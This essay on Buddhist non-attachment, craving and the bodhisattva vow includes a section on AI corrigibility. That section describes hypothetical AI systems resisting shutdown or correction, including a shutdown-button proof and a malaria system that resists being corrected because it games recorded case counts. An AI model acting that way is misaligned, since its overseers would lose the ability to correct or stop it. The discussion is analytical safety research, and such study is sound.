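# Buddhist non-attachment and the bodhisattva vow as a model of ambition without craving

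## The question and the terms it uses

In Buddhism, non-attachment means acting and caring without clinging to oneself, to results or to views. Buddhists value it because they believe that craving causes suffering and that suffering ends when craving does. Craving here means a thirst for pleasure, for continued existence or for non-existence. Many Buddhists also take a vow that looks like the largest want anyone could have. In the Mahāyāna ("Great Vehicle") movement, which arose in India around the start of the common era, a bodhisattva resolves to become a buddha to free all sentient beings, including animals and gods, from suffering, however many lifetimes it takes. The eighth-century monk Śāntideva wished to stay and destroy the world's sufferings "as long as space abides", in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva*.

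The two teachings appear to conflict. If craving causes suffering, longing to end all suffering everywhere seems likely to cause a great deal of it, especially since the longing will go unmet for an incalculably long time. A critic could argue that the bodhisattva still craves, only for something noble, or that the bodhisattva has stopped craving and so no longer really wants what the vow promises. Buddhist authors reject both descriptions, but their reasons depend on terms whose meanings are narrower or stranger than the usual English translations suggest.

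### Suffering, craving and the self

The teaching on craving comes from the four noble truths, which Buddhist tradition places in the Buddha's first sermon, to five monks in a deer park near Varanasi. In Access to Insight's *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta*, a translation by Piyadassi Thera, the Buddha first rejects two extremes, indulgence in sense-pleasure and self-mortification, and recommends a middle path between them. He then states the truths:

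1. Suffering (*duḥkha*). Birth, ageing, sickness and death are suffering, and so are meeting what one dislikes, parting from what one likes and not getting what one wants.
2. The origin of suffering. Craving produces it, and produces further rebirth as well.
3. The end of suffering. It comes with "the complete cessation of that very craving".
4. The path to that end. It has eight parts: right understanding, thought, speech, action, livelihood, effort, mindfulness and concentration.

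Each of the four noble truths comes with a task for the follower: to fully understand suffering, eradicate its origin, realize its cessation and develop the path. Effort is one of the path's eight parts, so the Buddha was not telling the monks to stop trying when he taught the end of craving.

"Suffering" is a loose translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha*, the first truth covers not only pain but also the frustration, alienation and despair that come from experiencing that nothing lasts, oneself included. It does not imply that every moment of life feels bad. In rough outline, the causal account behind the second truth begins with a person who does not grasp that everything is impermanent and so identifies some passing bodily and mental events as "I" and "mine". This identification leads to desire and aversion, which deepen the original ignorance and lead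 to another birth, followed again by old age and death. During this process, craving develops into clinging (*upādāna*), and a person can cling to opinions and the idea of a self as easily as to possessions.

The error at the start of the chain is belief in a self. Not-self is the teaching that no lasting, unitary self exists in or behind a person. Early Buddhists divided a person into five kinds of element: the body, feeling, perception, volition and consciousness. Their best-known argument for not-self is that a self would have to be permanent, or at least last through several lives, to explain how the same person continues from one life to the next, and none of the five elements lasts that long. The body ends at death, and a perception ends as soon as the eye or ear loses contact with its object. The conclusion that there is no self depends on an unstated premise, that a person consists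 of only these five elements. Because this premise is unstated, some modern interpreters conclude that the Buddha left room for a self beyond all experience. Classical Indian philosophers, both Buddhist and non-Buddhist, took him to deny the self outright, and their reading shaped the later tradition.

Buddhists who deny the self still accept that there are people. They often compare a person to a chariot. "Chariot" is a convenient name for a set of parts in the right arrangement, and it refers to nothing beyond those parts. In the same way, "person" is a convenient name for a causal series of bodily and mental events. The convention is useful. For instance, someone who identifies with the later stages of the series is less likely to smoke, because the illness will seem to be theirs. On this account, existential suffering starts when people take the convention to be more than a convention.

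Rebirth also does not require anything to pass from one life to the next. A causal process continues between lives, and good or bad actions shape what follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces an image that Śāntideva collected to illustrate this, in which a seal leaves an impression without moving into it, yet the impression is not wholly unrelated to the seal. Rebirth sets the timescale for both suffering and the bodhisattva vow. Death does not end suffering if another life follows, and a vow that spans countless lifetimes makes literal sense only to people who expect to have them.

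The doctrine of emptiness extends the denial of self from persons to everything. Scholars of the Abhidharma, the systematic philosophy of the earlier schools, held that a person can be analyzed into simple, momentary elements, and that these elements are fully real. Nāgārjuna, who founded the Madhyamaka or Middle Way school to which Śāntideva belonged, denied that even these elements are fully real, because he held that nothing has a nature of its own, independent of causes, parts and concepts. Ordinary things still exist on this view. Madhyamaka authors compared them to a mirage, which exists and has causes but misleads anyone who takes it for water. They applied the same analysis to living beings, their suffering and buddhahood. So anyone who takes the bodhisattva vow on Madhyamaka terms vows to free beings who do not exist in the way they appear to.

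### The arhat and the bodhisattva

The oldest Buddhist texts describe a goal that a person can complete. An arhat (*arahant* in Pali) has extinguished greed, hatred and delusion, has reached nirvana in this life, and will not be reborn. In *Arahants, Bodhisattvas, and Buddhas*, the Theravāda monk and scholar Bodhi quotes the stock description of an arhat as one who has "done what had to be done, laid down the burden". The Buddha was an arhat too. In the early discourses, his liberation is the same as his disciples', and he differs from them mainly in having found the path first and in his unmatched skill in teaching it.

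A bodhisattva aims to become a perfectly awakened buddha. Schlosser (2020), in *Mahāyāna features in early Kharoṣṭhī manuscripts from Gandhāra*, describes how early Buddhists ranked this goal against two others. An arhat reaches liberation by following a buddha's teaching. A solitary buddha (*pratyekabuddha*) reaches it without a teacher. A perfectly awakened buddha has the arhat's liberation together with omniscience and the ability to teach others. Reaching this last state takes many lives of preparation, which begins with the resolve to awaken (*bodhicitta*), the intention to reach buddhahood in order to free all beings. Schlosser adds that scholars have often seen the bodhisattva's compassion as the real difference, because it leads him to delay his own liberation until everyone else is liberated. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva (fl. 8th c.)*, the word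 *mahāyāna* at first meant this ambition to become a bodhisattva and eventually a buddha oneself, where others were content to follow the Buddha's teachings.

The arhat, like the bodhisattva, can act out of concern for others. Bodhi points to early discourses in which the Buddha ranks highest those who work for both their own good and the good of others, and in which he tells his first disciples to go out and preach out of compassion for the world. The Buddha's own story is less altruistic in these texts than in later legend. He sought liberation primarily for himself, and after finding it he was at first inclined to keep quiet. Nowhere in the early discourses does he urge a follower to take up the bodhisattva path. Bodhi finds this hard to reconcile with the path's later importance, and after trying several explanations he admits that none fully works.

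The arhat and the bodhisattva do not divide neatly between Theravāda, the school of Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia, and Mahāyāna. All the early schools agreed that Gautama had been a bodhisattva before he became the Buddha, and later Theravāda commentators accepted that a person might aim at buddhahood, though most would aim at arhatship. Drewes (2021), in *Mahāyāna Sūtras in Recent Scholarship*, notes that many individuals in modern Theravāda have identified as bodhisattvas without accepting the Mahāyāna scriptures. In ancient India, monks who studied Mahāyāna sutras took ordination in the ordinary lineages and lived in the same monasteries as monks who ignored those texts or thought them forgeries. Theravādins did not definitively reject the Mahāyāna sutras until the tenth century.

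The texts that condemn craving and the texts that celebrate the vow come from different periods. Many scholars now think the Buddha died around 405 BCE. His followers memorized his discourses, and the Pali Canon, the scripture of Theravāda, preserves one version of them. By the usual account, monks in Sri Lanka first wrote the canon down in the first century BCE. Drewes thinks Buddhists may have begun writing down texts one or two centuries before that date. He regards the evidence for the usual account as weak, since it comes from a two-verse passage in chronicles of the fourth or fifth century CE and later. Salomon, in *How the Gandharan Manuscripts Change Buddhist History*, dates the oldest surviving Buddhist manuscripts, birch-bark scrolls from the borderland of Pakistan and Afghanistan, to as early as the first century BCE, several centuries before the earliest Pali manuscripts.

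The Mahāyāna sutras are younger, though nobody knows by how much. The oldest known copy of one, a Perfection of Wisdom text from the same region, has a radiocarbon date that Schlosser puts most probably near 74 CE. The text itself is older, perhaps from the first century BCE, and by the fourth century CE most of the main Mahāyāna sutras existed. Śāntideva wrote in the late seventh or the first part of the eighth century, and no later than 763, because another author had quoted him by then. He lived more than a thousand years after the Buddha. His arguments show how a gifted Mahāyāna philosopher fitted the vow to the teaching on craving, but they are poor evidence for what the Buddha thought about it.

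### Goals without limits in AI research

A few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Buddhist teacher Jack Kornfield asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on stage whether the bodhisattva vow could underlie an AI system. Altman joked that he would gladly have Kornfield write ten pages of collective values and let the system follow them. *Why Buddhism and AI?*, an essay on Buddhism in Silicon Valley, recounts the exchange. Some researchers have seriously proposed the vow as a design principle. Judging such a proposal requires four terms from the study of artificial agents. All four can be explained with one example, in which a health ministry gives an AI system the job of preventing malaria.

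A maximizer always picks the option it expects to produce the most of what it values. If the malaria system were a maximizer, it would keep working as long as it could find a plan that would lead to even one fewer case. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set threshold, so a satisficing system would accept any plan it expected to keep cases below, say, a thousand a year.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to find the same means useful, such as resources and survival. Money, computers and continued operation would help an AI system whether its goal were to fight malaria or to win at chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012.

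Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, goal change and shutdown by its legitimate overseers. If the ministry found that the insecticide was poisoning rivers and ordered a halt, a corrigible system would stop. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the idea to Nate Soares and colleagues, who set it out in 2015. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system changes.

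The worry about a goal without limits is that it always favors staying on over shutdown, unless something else in the system's goals counts against staying on. There is always more of the good thing to bring about, and a system that is off brings about none of it. A goal with a limit has at least some point past which further operation adds nothing.

Thorstad examines a formal version of this reasoning by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. An agent has a shutdown button that someone may press. It can try to prevent this, leave the button alone, or press the button itself. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it cares only about the results of its choices, not about tampering with the button as such. He then proves that the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button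 unpressed, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. The proof applies whether the agent's reasons are cruel or kind, so it covers an agent that prefers to stay on because it thinks it can do more good that way.

A kind goal also fails to remove the worry because training may leave a system with a goal that is only roughly right. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) points out that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to its goals. If the malaria system has learned to reduce recorded cases when the ministry wanted fewer actual ones, it will have a reason to resist correction, because once corrected it would test more people and record more cases. More generally, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that benefit to humans and corrigibility are logically independent. An assistant can respond to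 every human instruction and do no good, or do good on balance while ignoring attempts to control it.

Thorstad himself doubts that arguments of this kind support all the conclusions people have drawn from them. He argues that an agent may have many final goals, possibly including respect for human preferences. Survival could serve one of these goals without serving the whole set, so we cannot predict that the agent will resist shutdown unless we know what its goals are and how much weight each has. This objection is directly relevant to the bodhisattva, because a compassionate agent would presumably care about the people who want to switch it off. Whether it resisted would then depend largely on how it weighed their wishes against the needs of all the beings it has still to help.

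The apparent conflict between ending craving and vowing to free everyone thus contains three separate questions. Is wanting without craving coherent, so that a person could work fully for a result without clinging to it? Is the vow a maximizing goal, which obliges the bodhisattva always to choose whatever frees the most beings? Would an AI built on the vow be safe, in that it would accept correction and shutdown with its work unfinished? Answering one question does not settle the others. Someone might want without craving and still maximize. A monk might keep the vow for a lifetime and harm nobody, but this would not show that an AI built on it is safe, because the monk has a body that tires, a monastic rule to obey and very little power, and an AI need not have any of these limits.

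## Craving and the desires Buddhism keeps

Buddhists use "craving" (*taṇhā* in Pali) more narrowly than English speakers use "desire". The Buddha names three cravings in *Setting the Wheel of Dhamma in Motion*, another translation of the first sermon. The obvious one is craving for sense pleasure. Another is craving for existence, which is the wish to go on being someone, preferably someone important. A person who rescues people in order to be admired as a hero does good but still has this craving.

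Buddhists count craving for non-existence, the wish to be rid of oneself, among the causes of suffering, even though nirvana ends rebirth. The translator of *The Shorter Lion's Roar Discourse* explains that anyone who longs for annihilation still assumes there is a self to annihilate, and that clinging to this assumption at death leads to another life, possibly an unconscious one. The Thai monk and scholar P. A. Payutto gives a more everyday argument in *The Buddhist Teachings on Desire*, a chapter of *Buddhadhamma*, his survey of Buddhist doctrine. A man wants to die because the woman he loves is marrying someone else. If a friend tells him that she is still unmarried and surely loves him, he stops wanting to die at once. He had wanted to escape something unbearable and saw no other way than death. On this account, a Buddhist who is disgusted with life and therefore tries to stop wanting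 anything is still craving.

### Clinging and the raft

The Buddha places craving late in a series of twelve causes called dependent origination. In Bodhi's annotated translation of the *Saṁyutta Nikāya* on dhamma.gift, the series begins with ignorance and passes through consciousness and the senses to contact between a sense and its object. Contact gives rise to feeling, and feeling to craving. Craving leads to clinging, then to existence, birth, and ageing and death. If ignorance ceases, everything that depends on it ceases too.

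The step from feeling to craving matters most for the question of ambition. Feeling here means the pleasant, painful or neutral tone of an experience. Even arhats have feelings; Payutto points out that they get hungry. Craving usually follows feeling without any thought, but thought can interrupt it. For example, someone enjoying a melodious sound no longer wants to sit and listen after recognizing it as an alarm. By contrast, in another discourse on dhamma.gift, the Buddha warns that craving increases in a person who keeps contemplating the gratification in things.

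An ancient commentary that Bodhi cites glosses clinging as tight grasping. The Buddha lists four kinds, and Buddhaghosa, in *Visuddhimagga*, a fifth-century manual of doctrine and meditation, keeps the same list:

- **Sensual pleasures.** This kind is nearly the same as sensual craving.
- **Views.** This kind covers wrong opinions about the world, such as nihilism.
- **Rules and vows.** Some Indian ascetics believed that an observance could purify them by itself. Bodhi mentions people who vowed to live like dogs.
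- **A doctrine of self.** This is the belief that the body, feelings or some other part of a person is, or belongs to, a self.

The scholastic definition of clinging to rules and vows applies only to non-Buddhists, so it does not include the bodhisattva vow. A bodhisattva could still come to care more about having kept the vow than about the beings it was meant to help.

Bodhi observes that in this discourse craving produces the fourth kind of clinging, the view of self, whereas many summaries of Buddhism put belief in a self at the start of the causal chain. He notes that the ignorance in this discourse means not knowing the four noble truths. If he is right, a good argument against the self will not be enough to end the belief, because craving will keep giving people a reason to hold it. The translator of *The Shorter Lion's Roar Discourse* goes further, arguing that a person can cling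 to "I have no self" as readily as to "I have a self", and that the Buddha therefore set aside the question of whether the self exists. Classical Buddhist philosophers took the Buddha to deny the self, so they would reject this account of his teaching, but they could accept the warning about clinging.

*The Water-Snake Simile* contains the best-known treatment of clinging to views. A monk named Ariṭṭha believes that the acts the Buddha calls obstructions do not obstruct anyone. A commentary suggests that he had sex in mind and had reasoned that if monks may enjoy soft carpets, they may also enjoy women. The Buddha rebukes him and compares a student of the teaching to a man hunting a water-snake. If the man grabs the snake by the tail, it bites him. If he pins it with a forked stick and takes it by the neck, it can coil around his arm without harming him.

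The Buddha then describes a traveler who reaches a wide stretch of water with no ferry or bridge. The near shore is dangerous and the far shore is safe. He ties grass, twigs and branches into a raft and paddles across with his hands and feet. The monks agree that he would be foolish to carry the raft on his head from then on out of gratitude. He should leave it on the bank or sink it. The Buddha says his teaching, like the raft, is for crossing over and not for holding on to.

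Readers often take the raft to mean that a Buddhist should hold no firm views. The translator objects that they overlook the snake, which the man has to grasp firmly and in the right place. He criticizes the *Diamond Sutra*, a major Mahāyāna text, for teaching that one must let go of the raft in order to cross, whereas in the Pali discourse the traveler lets go only when he is safely across. On his reading, non-attachment to views is compatible with complete commitment to a method until the crossing is complete, which will take a very long time for a bodhisattva who means to bring everyone across.

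### Wholesome desire

The Buddhist path calls for desire. In the standard definition of right effort, which Buddhadhamma quotes, a monk "generates desire" (*chanda*) to prevent and abandon bad states of mind and to produce and maintain good ones. Buddhists who want to be specific call the approved sort *kusala-chanda*, wholesome desire.

Buddhist texts use these terms less consistently than this suggests. In one discourse the Buddha calls *chanda* the root of suffering, where it plainly means craving. In another he says that all things are rooted in *chanda*, at the start of a list that ends in nirvana. Ancient commentators therefore held that *chanda* could mean craving, the bare wish to act, or the desire for what is good. Payutto merges the last two and reserves *chanda* for them, which leaves him with one word for bad desire and one for good. He acknowledges that this is a simplification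 and that no single passage sets out all three senses together. The Buddha clearly approved of some desires and condemned others, but later systematizers did much to create the neat pair of terms.

Payutto illustrates the difference with two examples. Sarah sees a dirty floor, wants it clean and picks up a broom. She enjoys both the sweeping and the clean floor. Harry does not care about the floor, but his mother has promised him sweets if he sweeps it. He sweeps badly, and she has to watch him. Sarah wants to sweep because sweeping produces the clean floor she wants. Sweeping gets Harry sweets only because of his mother's bargain, and he would skip it if he could get them without it. Payutto concludes that craving is a poor source of action because it more often makes people idle, and when it does make them act, it tempts them to cheat.

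His account yields four marks by which an observer could try to tell the two apart.

| Mark | Craving | Wholesome desire |
|---|---|---|
| What the desire is for | A pleasant feeling, or something that will supply one | The good condition of the thing or being itself |
| Reference to a self | The person wants to have, to be or to escape something | It makes no difference who benefits or gets the credit |
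| When the desire is met | The person wants more | The desire ends, because the work is done |
| When the desire is frustrated | Anxiety, envy, anger and shortcuts | The person looks for the causes, without distress |

Some of these marks are easy to test. Offering a person the reward without the work, as in Harry's case, shows what the desire is for. To test for self-reference, Payutto suggests that people ask themselves whether they would still care how a loved one fared if that person no longer gave them pleasure or security. His benchmark is the love of parents who stand by a child whom everyone else has abandoned. Even they usually fall short of the ideal, because they also want a child they can be proud of.

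The mark about frustration is harder to use. Payutto holds that wholesome desire does not produce suffering even when it fails, and that suffering arises only when craving has interfered. Suppose a doctor works for years against an epidemic, wants only her patients' recovery, and despairs when they die. Payutto could reply that her despair shows she also craved something, perhaps her own success. But if despair always counts as proof of craving, no case could count against the claim that wholesome desire is free of suffering. Testing the claim would require identifying the doctor's motives by the other marks before seeing how she takes failure. If people who want something for its own sake and without reference to themselves also turned out to bear failure calmly, that would then be a discovery rather than a matter of definition.

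In practice the two kinds of desire mix. Someone may decide to eat moderately for their health and a moment later think about looking better than the neighbors. One medical student wants to be rich, another wants to be famous, and a third has seen sick people and wants them to be well. The student who wants fame may come to love medicine and still take the job that pays best. Payutto thinks that everyone who has not reached awakening has mixed desires like these.

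Payutto also thinks that good people suffer in a way that bad people do not. A teacher who has tried everything with a pupil asks why the pupil will not improve. Someone who has worked to make a community self-reliant resents its slow progress. In the worst case, a person sets out to build a virtuous society, meets obstacles, clings more tightly to his own opinions and ends up using violence against people he sees as uncooperative. Payutto blames craving, conceit and fixed views, but he concedes that the process can start with wholesome desire. Even without craving, wholesome desire can go wrong if the person misunderstands what would do good, so Payutto insists that wisdom has to accompany it.

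Part of that wisdom is knowing when not to help. Payutto describes kindness, compassion and joy in others' success as forms of wholesome desire toward living beings in different circumstances. He adds equanimity, which applies when others can or should take responsibility for themselves. Parents who want a toddler to walk stay close enough to help if she trips, but they do not carry her everywhere for fear she might fall. He calls this restraint the highest form of wishing someone well.

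### The paradox of desire

Critics have long suspected that a person who wants to be free of desire cannot succeed. The argument is easiest to assess when its premises are separate:

1. To end suffering, a person must give up all desire.
2. Nobody gives up all desire without practising the path.
3. Nobody practises the path without desiring its goal.
4. Nobody can get rid of desire by means of desire.

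It follows that nobody can end suffering, and that the Buddha asked for the impossible. Without the last premise, the others show only that people have at least one desire while they are on the path, which no Buddhist needs to deny.

The last premise comes from a brahmin named Uṇṇābha. In Access to Insight's *Brahmana Sutta*, he visits the Buddha's attendant Ānanda in a park at Kosambi and asks what the holy life is for. Ānanda answers that its aim is to abandon desire. Asked how, he describes the monk's training in four kinds of concentration, the first of which is founded on desire. Uṇṇābha objects that such a path could never end, because it is impossible to abandon desire by means of desire. Ānanda asks whether he had a desire to come to the park, and whether that desire subsided when he arrived. Uṇṇābha says yes to both, and gives the same answers about his persistence, intent and deliberation.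 Ānanda says that an arhat's desire to become an arhat likewise subsided when he became one. Uṇṇābha is convinced and becomes a lay follower.

The example refutes the last premise, since the wish to reach the park led to the walk that ended the wish. It does not show that anyone can end all desires this way, because a man who reaches the park may then want lunch. The comparison works for the arhat because he has reached a state without craving. Reaching that state ends his other cravings and also fulfills his wish to reach it, so that wish ends too.

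Buddhists disagree about which desire Ānanda meant. *Saṁyutta Nikāya 51.15* uses the Pali word *chanda* for both the desire that monks abandon and the desire they use to abandon it. According to an ancient commentary, the desire they abandon is craving, so they use a good desire to remove a bad one. On that reading, an ambiguous word confused Uṇṇābha. Payutto thinks the example of the park requires a single desire that brings about its own end. He writes that craving "ends by abandonment" and wholesome desire "by accomplishment". A monk should drop a craving as soon as he notices it, but should act on a wholesome desire until he has achieved its aim.

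Even craving can help at the beginning. Ānanda told a nun who had fallen in love with him that a monk may hear of another monk's liberation, crave the same, and use that craving to abandon craving. The Buddha's half-brother Nanda was pining for a woman he had left behind, so the Buddha showed him the nymphs of a heavenly realm and promised him their company if he persevered as a monk. Nanda practiced at first to win the nymphs, but he came to see the point of the training and became an arhat. The Buddha seldom used this method. Payutto compares it to rewarding a child for reading, which works only if the child comes to like books.

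Western philosophers debated the paradox around 1980 in the journal *Philosophy East and West*. John Visvader and A. L. Herman argued that it was genuine. Herman thought it could even be useful, because a practitioner who sees that neither desiring nor refusing to desire will get him to nirvana has nothing left to try and may let go. Wayne Alt answered that there was no paradox, because the Buddha told people to give up craving, not all desire. David Webster later studied the many Pali words that English translators render as "desire" and came to a similar view.

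The texts strongly support Alt's denial of the first premise, since the Buddha often tells monks to arouse desire. But if "craving" means the kind of desire that does harm, the word condemns a desire as well as describing it, much as "cruelty" both describes and condemns an act. The more condemnation we build into the word, the less we learn from the statement that craving causes suffering. The statement is informative only if we can recognize craving by some other feature, such as its reference to a self.

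The same test applies to the wish for nirvana. Payutto counts it as craving if the person imagines nirvana as a pleasant place to live forever or as obliteration, and as wholesome if the person sees what greed, hatred and delusion do and is drawn to a mind without them. Herman's paradox therefore applies only to practitioners whose wish is of the first kind.

### A desire that never reaches the park

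Ānanda's answer covers desires that subside once a person fulfills them. Uṇṇābha reached the park, and an arhat has finished his task. But someone who wants every sentient being to be free will not fulfill that desire in the foreseeable future, so it will not subside in this way. Ānanda gives no reason to think that such a desire would end, or that it would be harmless while it lasted.

It also conflicts with one of the four marks. Payutto describes craving as endless, because each pleasure makes a person want more, and wholesome desire as stopping when the work is complete. But a desire to free all beings does not stop either. From the outside, an agent who always has more beings to help looks much like one who can never have enough. The other marks have to distinguish them: whether the desire is for the beings themselves, whether it refers to a self, and what happens when it is frustrated.

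Payutto recognizes a wholesome desire that continues after craving ends. A traditional list of eighteen qualities of a buddha includes "unremitting wholesome desire", and he uses it to answer people who expect arhats to be listless. Arhats have no unfinished business of their own, he says, so they give all their thought to the happiness of others. This seems to conflict with his statement that wholesome desire ends when its goal is achieved. The two claims are compatible if awakening fulfills a person's desire to awaken but not his desire for the good of others. The Buddha, for example, began teaching after his awakening and continued for the rest of his life.

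Payutto's example of a janitor suggests another way to make an endless aim bearable. A janitor who wants a clean building will never be finished, because floors get dirty again, but he can take satisfaction in the clean floor he gets each time he sweeps. A person with an unlimited aim might live similarly, completing one act of help after another without measuring each against the total that remains. This explains how such a person could avoid despair, but not which act he should choose next or how much he may do to other people to get it done.

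### Experiments on mindfulness, motivation and helping

Payutto's claim that people can work hard without craving is partly about psychology. Experimenters have tested a related idea by giving people short mindfulness exercises, in which they attend to the present moment without judging it, and then measuring how much they want to work or help.

In *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance* (2018), Andrew Hafenbrack and Kathleen Vohs report five experiments. Some participants followed guided instructions to attend to their breath or body, while others did something else, such as letting their minds wander or reading the news. They were then given ordinary tasks, like editing a business memo. The meditators were less motivated to do the tasks, and their lower arousal and weaker focus on the future statistically accounted for the difference. Yet in most comparisons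 they performed about as well as everyone else. Hafenbrack and Vohs suggest that meditation also took people's minds off their worries, which helped them concentrate and made up for the lost motivation.

Neither the drop in motivation nor the unchanged performance bears directly on wholesome desire, though a critic of Buddhism could cite the first and a defender the second. People who edit a memo for an experimenter have little reason to care about it, so they are closer to Harry than to Sarah. If the exercise weakened their interest in a reward, Payutto would expect them to feel less like working. The tasks were also short, and people can do a short task well without much enthusiasm, which may not be true of a project that takes years.

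In *Minding Your Own Business?*, Michael Poulin and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of mindfulness on helping depended on how people saw themselves. In their first study, they measured whether 366 participants thought of themselves mainly as separate individuals or mainly in terms of their relationships and groups. They then assigned participants to a brief mindfulness exercise or a control exercise and gave them a chance to volunteer to stuff envelopes for a charity. Mindfulness reduced helping among the more independent people and increased it among the more interdependent. In the second study, the researchers prompted 325 participants to think of themselves in one way or the other before the exercise, and the same pattern appeared. Because the researchers assigned the prompt, the second study is better evidence that self-image made the difference, rather than some other trait that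 goes with it.

This counts against the idea that calm alone will make people kind. It still fits the Buddhist account, because Payutto traces wholesome desire to reflection on what is good for oneself and others, and a breathing exercise need not include such reflection. Someone who quiets his wants for a few minutes may then act on the idea of himself he already had.

These exercises are a weak substitute for non-attachment in any of its senses. They may briefly loosen people's concern with results, but they are not designed to change their views or their belief in a self, which Buddhists expect to take years of training, if not lifetimes. The experimenters also did not make anyone fail repeatedly at something they cared about, as a bodhisattva should expect to do most of the time. A closer test would be to follow experienced practitioners who do difficult work for others, such as nurses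 in a poor district, and record both their distress and their effort when their patients keep dying.

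## The bodhisattva vow and the effort it asks for

Buddhists in East Asia usually recite the bodhisattva's aim as four great vows. NTI Reader's *众生无边誓愿度*, an entry in a dictionary of Chinese Buddhist terms, gives the wording, which comes to this in paraphrase:

1. Sentient beings have no limit, and I vow to free them.
2. Afflictions have no end, and I vow to eradicate them.
3. The teachings are infinite, and I vow to learn them.
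4. Buddhahood is supreme, and I vow to attain it.

Afflictions are states of mind, such as greed, hatred and delusion, that cause suffering. The formula appears in the *Platform Sutra*, a scripture of the Chinese school that became Zen in Japan, and in a manual of Tiantai, the school of the sixth-century monk Zhiyi. According to 500 Yojanas' *Bodhisattvas*, a bodhisattva makes the four vows when he first aspires to awaken. Zen practitioners renew the vows by chanting them every morning, according to Zen Deshimaru's *Shigu Seigan Mon*.

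In three of the four vows, a person promises to finish something the vow itself describes as endless. Sources also disagree about which vow is most important. According to Zen Deshimaru's commentary, the vow to free all beings contains the other three, presumably because nobody can free others without overcoming his own afflictions, learning the teachings and becoming a buddha. YMBA's *Determining The Bodhicitta* starts from the vow to attain buddhahood and presents the other three as supports for it. Zhiyi put the two aims side by side, and *Meditation Practices of the T'ien-t'ai School* summarizes his teaching as seeking buddhahood above and saving sentient beings below.

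The fourfold formula is probably not very old. In *questions on bodhisattva vow*, a post to a mailing list for scholars of India, Lusthaus (2008) writes that the vows appear relatively late and that the earlier Mahāyāna literature lacks them. Some scholars guess that the vows originated in China in the fifth or sixth century, but he considers this mere speculation.

In the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, his verse guide to the bodhisattva's life, Śāntideva divides the resolve to awaken into two kinds, aspiring and setting out (1.15–16). He compares them to wishing to go on a journey and actually traveling. Aspiring already brings great results, but only setting out produces merit, or good karma, in an unbroken stream. Once someone takes up the resolve with no intention of turning back, he says, merit accumulates even while that person sleeps. A beginner can therefore make the vow sincerely long before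 being able to act on much of it.

His best-known verse, the wish to stay as long as space abides, comes near the end of the book (10.55), in a chapter of prayers. In an earlier chapter, Śāntideva makes a similar wish with a different end point. He asks to be a source of life for beings everywhere "until they pass away from pain", in the translation that the Buddhist magazine Tricycle reprints. A person who meant this would stop when the work was complete, even if space still existed.

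### Kings, boatmen and shepherds

Schlosser reports the view that a bodhisattva puts off nirvana until everyone else has reached it. Lusthaus points out that this claim is everywhere in Western books about Buddhism but much rarer in Buddhist texts, and that specialists disagree about the passages that seem to support it. He does not think Western scholars invented it. The philosopher Asaṅga, who probably lived in the fourth century, wrote that some Buddhists hurry towards nirvana because they loathe and fear life. A well-trained bodhisattva, he wrote, has overcome this fear and so delays his final passing away to help others. Asaṅga suggested that the length of the delay may vary with the bodhisattva's accomplishments, and did not say that it lasts until every being is free.

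People who hold the common belief also confuse putting off departure from the cycle of rebirth with putting off buddhahood. Unlike an arhat, a bodhisattva declines to leave the cycle early. But he has no general reason to put off buddhahood, since he wants it precisely because a buddha can help more beings than anyone else can. In the same collection in Tricycle, the Dalai Lama describes the bodhisattva as thinking, "For their sake, I must attain enlightenment!"

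Tibetan authors do recognize a bodhisattva who wants to reach buddhahood last, but as one of three styles of resolve. The nineteenth-century master Patrul Rinpoche compares the three to occupations in *Three Degrees of Courage for Arousing Bodhicitta*, an extract from his *The Words of My Perfect Teacher*. A king gains power before looking after his subjects, and a bodhisattva of this style wants to become a buddha before freeing others. A boatman reaches the far shore together with his passengers. A shepherd walks behind his flock and sees it safe before he rests. Patrul calls the king's way the least courageous and the shepherd's the most. Tradition assigns the boatman's resolve to Maitreya, the next buddha, and the shepherd's to Mañjuśrī, the bodhisattva of wisdom.

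In a story that Tricycle reprints from Lhakpa Yeshe's *Ten Tales from Tibet* (2017), Patrul's students argue over which way is best. He tells them that it depends on a person's character and that thinking one's own way superior is a sign of ego. His own book, which does rank the ways, is better evidence of his doctrine than a modern retelling. Still, a teacher could hold both views, because a student who chooses the shepherd's way to be braver than everyone else misses its point.

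Wisdom Library's *The Great Chariot*, by the fourteenth-century Tibetan master Longchenpa, suggests that the shepherd's resolve to awaken last describes his motivation, not the order in which bodhisattvas awaken. Read literally, the resolve would defeat itself if everyone adopted it, since each would be waiting for all the others to go first. Longchenpa writes that the kingly bodhisattva reaches liberation in thirty-three measureless aeons, the helmsman in seven and the shepherd in three. The shepherd, who is most willing to be last, arrives first because caring less about his own arrival makes him progress faster. On this account, the three styles describe how much a person's own awakening matters to him, and a shepherd who really stayed behind forever would be an exception.

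Some Buddhists do accept the postponement. In Tricycle, Tetsuo Unno describes the bodhisattva in Pure Land Buddhism, whose followers rely on the Buddha Amida to save them, as one who holds off entering nirvana in order to save others. Yet in this story Amida has already become a buddha, and he holds back only from withdrawing into a transcendent state while anyone remains unsaved. The *Lotus Sutra*, an early Mahāyāna scripture, removes much of the problem by describing the Buddha as a cosmic figure who continues to help beings. As Lusthaus notes, if a buddha can still act after nirvana, nobody has to choose between entering nirvana and helping others.

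### How large the aim is

The vow has no obvious limit on how many beings it covers, how long it lasts or how much it promises each of them.

Śāntideva speaks of liberating "the infinite realms of beings". It is hard to say whether he meant infinity in the mathematical sense. According to Lusthaus, Buddhist cosmologies usually leave open whether a fixed stock of beings goes from life to life or new ones can appear, and Buddhists have mostly not been interested in the question. The answer affects what the vow could achieve. If the number is finite and no new beings appear, there could be a last being to free, and freeing it would fulfill the vow. If the number is infinite and only finitely many become free in any age, each being might eventually be freed, but the bodhisattva would never finish, because there would never be a day on which all of them were free.

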